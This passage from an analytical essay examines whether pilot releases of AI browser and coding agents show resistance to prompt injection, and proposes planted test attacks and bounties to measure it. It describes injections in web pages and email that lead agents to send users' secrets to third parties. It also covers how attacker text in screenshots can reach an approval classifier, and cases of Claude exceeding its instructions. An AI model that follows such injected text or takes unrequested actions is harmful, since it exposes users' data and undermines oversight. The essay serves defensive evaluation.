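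A pilot also tests an agent's resistance to injection only when the agent encounters an attack. The table shows how likely a clean record would be after 100,000 sessions if attacks succeeded 11.2 percent of the time, the rate Anthropic measured at the start of its pilot. The last column gives the highest attack success rate that would still be plausible after a clean record.

| Sessions containing an attack | Attacks encountered | Chance of a clean record at 11.2% | Highest plausible success rate after a clean record |
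|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 89% | 95% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 30% | 26% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | less than 0.001% | 3% |

If attacks were rare, an agent that fell for one in nine could easily get through the pilot without falling for any. To show that fewer than 1 percent of attacks succeed, the pilot would need about 300 attacks. At one attack per 10,000 sessions, that would take 3 million sessions, 30 times as many as in the example.

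The first two rows may be the realistic ones. Khodayari and colleagues found injections on about one in 124,000 public web pages. If each session covered ten such pages, the pilot would have encountered about eight injections, most of them crude. Email could add more, but nobody has published a comparable figure for inboxes.

### How a pilot differs from what follows

In ordinary software, a fault that requires a very rare combination of inputs hardly matters. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running. But an attacker who finds such a combination can supply it every day.

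Ladkin and Littlewood give an example that resembles prompt injection. Some critical software has a maintenance mode in which it stops doing its main job, and a particular combination of inputs switches this mode on. The operating history usually contains no examples of the mode, so even a very long clean record can't show what will happen when that combination occurs. They add that a malicious insider who knew the combination could disable the software almost continuously.

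Attackers also have more reason to invest in an attack as the number of users grows. When Atlas launched, OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, predicted that adversaries would "spend significant time and resources" on attacking ChatGPT agent. A pilot exposes the agent only to attackers who are interested at the time. Running it longer would give a more precise estimate of the risk from those attackers, but not of the risk from later ones.

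The mix of users also changes when a pilot opens to the public. Anthropic picked trusted testers for its pilot and steered them away from sensitive sites. Suppose a session in an email inbox is 20 times as risky as any other, and inboxes account for 5 percent of sessions in the pilot but 40 percent among the public. The average risk would be 4.4 times as high for the public, and the 300 possible incidents would become about 1,300. Selection could also make the pilot riskier than public use, since early testers may deliberately try risky things that ordinary customers would not.

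Keeping to trusted sites may reduce exposure less than it seems. In December 2026, The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* reported that Alibaba Cloud, a major cloud computing provider, had been sending AI agents prompts that asked for local data and operating instructions. The company described the prompts as part of its anti-abuse measures and said it would stop. A careful user could reasonably have trusted such a provider's site.

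The product changes too, and Littlewood and Strigini warn that a repair can introduce a new fault of any size. At Anthropic, for example, a safeguard against hacking switched some sessions to a fallback model that was easier to hijack. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that only a long run without failures after the repair can restore confidence. If the example pilot had gone through four versions with equal numbers of sessions, a strict observer would count only the last 25,000 sessions, and the 300 possible incidents would become 1,200.

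Discarding all the earlier sessions seems too harsh when most updates make an agent safer. But it is hard to decide how much of the old evidence to keep, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure how similar two programs are. They also considered whether a developer's record with earlier products could help. If a method has succeeded all *n* times, and the observer again starts with no opinion, the expected chance of success next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After three successful expansions of a product, the observer could be only 80 percent confident in the fourth.

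Finally, a successful attack may go unseen. An agent that forwards copies of a user's emails leaves the originals where they were. If users and the company together notice only a fraction of incidents, the bound becomes:

highest plausible incident rate = 3 / (sessions × share of incidents noticed)

If only one incident in ten gets noticed, a pilot with no known incidents is consistent with up to 3,000 incidents in 10 million sessions, instead of up to 300. Adding the corrections for inbox use and the four versions raises that limit to about 53,000. The inputs are invented, and the limit isn't a forecast. But none of these corrections is extreme, and the total doesn't yet include any change in the attackers.

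### What the companies reported from the field

The published attack success rates come from tests, not from the pilots' users. Anthropic published its first rates in the same post that announced the pilot, before the 1,000 users could have provided any data. It also cited improvements in tests to justify the wider releases of November 2025 and summer 2026.

Anthropic wanted the pilot to reveal things that internal testing could not reproduce, such as what people ask for, which sites they visit and how malicious content appears in practice. It planned to use these findings to improve its classifiers, models and permission controls. At the general release, Anthropic said that the attack library it uses for training draws partly on "real-world monitoring", but it doesn't say how many attacks came from that monitoring or whether any succeeded against a user.

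In its March 2026 post on agent design, OpenAI wrote that attacks developed against ChatGPT most often try to make it send secret information from a conversation to a third party. In most of the cases OpenAI knows about, the model refuses. For the rest, OpenAI built a safeguard called Safe Url, which detects when the agent is about to send out something it learned in the conversation. The product then asks the user or blocks the transmission. OpenAI didn't say how many attacks got past the model or Safe Url.

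None of the system cards, announcements and security posts described here reports how many attacks users' agents encountered or how many succeeded. Outside records cannot supply these numbers either. *OpenAI Admits Ongoing Security Risks from Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic AI* (2025), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, notes that nobody had reported specific harm from such attacks on AI browsers. The monitor relies on news reports, so an attack that neither the victim nor a journalist noticed would not appear in it.

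### From approving actions to automatic approval

Since the pilot, Anthropic has replaced most of the extension's confirmations with a classifier that approves actions automatically. Its most detailed evidence for this change comes from Claude Code, its coding agent.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 percent of permission prompts. Anthropic also commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which one prompt during each coding session showed a clearly dangerous command. Testers stopped the command 13.6 percent of the time, while auto mode blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers' rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

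This is good evidence that frequent confirmations offer weak protection. But the testers worked in an environment set up for the study, so they had less to lose than people whose own files were at stake. A browser user may also judge a request to email a stranger more easily than a programmer judges one command among dozens.

Anthropic also compared real Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 percent of flagged sessions where users approved actions manually and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. These are the closest figures either company gives to a real-world incident rate, but they include unintended harm from any cause, not just injections, and the rate across all sessions is unknown. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

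Two outside tests used deliberate attacks. Trajectory Labs ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each, and no attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But Anthropic's latest models had an average attack success rate of only 0.09 percent on the same test without safeguards, so auto mode had almost nothing to stop. The test also used Trajectory Labs' own browser connection instead of Anthropic's extension. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Auto mode missed 12 percent of these attacks at first and 7 percent after Anthropic strengthened it.

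The classifiers in the two products also appear to receive different information. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the coding classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the files and pages the agent has read, so an attacker's text in them cannot directly influence it. In the browser, according to Anthropic's safety guide, the automatic check has access to the latest screenshot, which it probably needs to interpret a click at a given point on the screen. But a screenshot can contain an attacker's text, so the results from Claude Code may overstate how well the check works in the browser.

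According to the same account of Claude Code, an early version of the classifier blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 harmless actions and missed 17 percent of 52 real actions in which Claude had exceeded its instructions. Anthropic says auto mode should not replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. It also says the data in its August article apply specifically to Claude Code, although in October it announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps. Auto mode did very well in the browser tests in Anthropic's system cards, which are more relevant to the extension.

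The pilot could support automatic approval only if confirmations had prevented few attacks during it. In Liao and colleagues' simulations, attentive users prevented about three quarters of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. If pilot users did as well, removing confirmations without a replacement would quadruple the number of incidents. If they did no better than the paid testers, it would add only about 16 percent. Trusted volunteers who had just read Anthropic's warnings were probably more attentive than the average customer, so their clean record would be weaker evidence that the agent is safe without confirmations.

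Anthropic could check this against its records of actions that pilot users refused. When a user refused an action they had not asked for, an attack may already have got past the model. Anthropic has reported that Claude Code users reject 3 percent of permission prompts, but its announcements give no equivalent figure for the browser pilot.

### What a staged release could measure

A company could run harmless test attacks on pilot users who had agreed to this in advance, much as employers test their staff with fake phishing emails. For example, it could send an email telling the agent to open a page the company controls, and count each visit as a success. Three attacks for each of 1,000 users would provide 3,000 trials of the complete product under the permissions people really use. If none succeeded, the highest plausible success rate for attacks of that kind would be about 0.1 percent,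 or 0.3 percent if each user's three results were so alike that they counted as one.

Planted attacks would also show how many successful attacks users and monitors notice, which is the missing number in the calculation for unseen incidents. However, the company can only plant techniques it knows about.

Exposure needs its own count, such as confirmed injections per million sessions, broken down by whether they arrived through email, web pages or shared documents. Reviewers would have to check a monitor's alerts for false positives. Google's scan of the public web produced an overwhelming number of these from harmless text about prompt injection, such as research papers and security articles. Reviewers would also have to read a random sample of sessions that raised no alert. If one such session in 10,000 contained an attack, they would need to read about 30,000 to have a 95 percent chance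 of finding at least one. Reviewing these sessions would require users' consent and probably an AI reviewer.

Researchers seeking bounties can find attacks that the company has not thought of, and OpenAI already rewards those who identify new ways to inject prompts. Before each expansion, a company could offer a reward for breaking the exact version it is about to release, with every safeguard running, and publish the number of participants, attempts and scenarios broken. If many skilled people tried for a $50,000 reward and nobody claimed it, that would suggest a working attack costs more than $50,000 to develop. The company could then compare this amount with what a criminal might earn by attacking the larger group of users.

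A company could use the results to decide what the agent may do. For example, it could let the agent make payments without confirmation only up to a limit that keeps the highest plausible loss per attack encountered at $1.

| Planted attacks with no success | Highest plausible success rate | Payment limit without confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | $100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | $1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | $10,000 |

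The company could test automatic approval by turning it on for a random half of users, keeping confirmations on for the rest, and sending both groups the same planted attacks. If the company changed the model or safeguards, it would return the payment limit to its lowest level until the new version passed the same tests. The limit would also need an expiry date, because attackers can improve even when the product stays the same.
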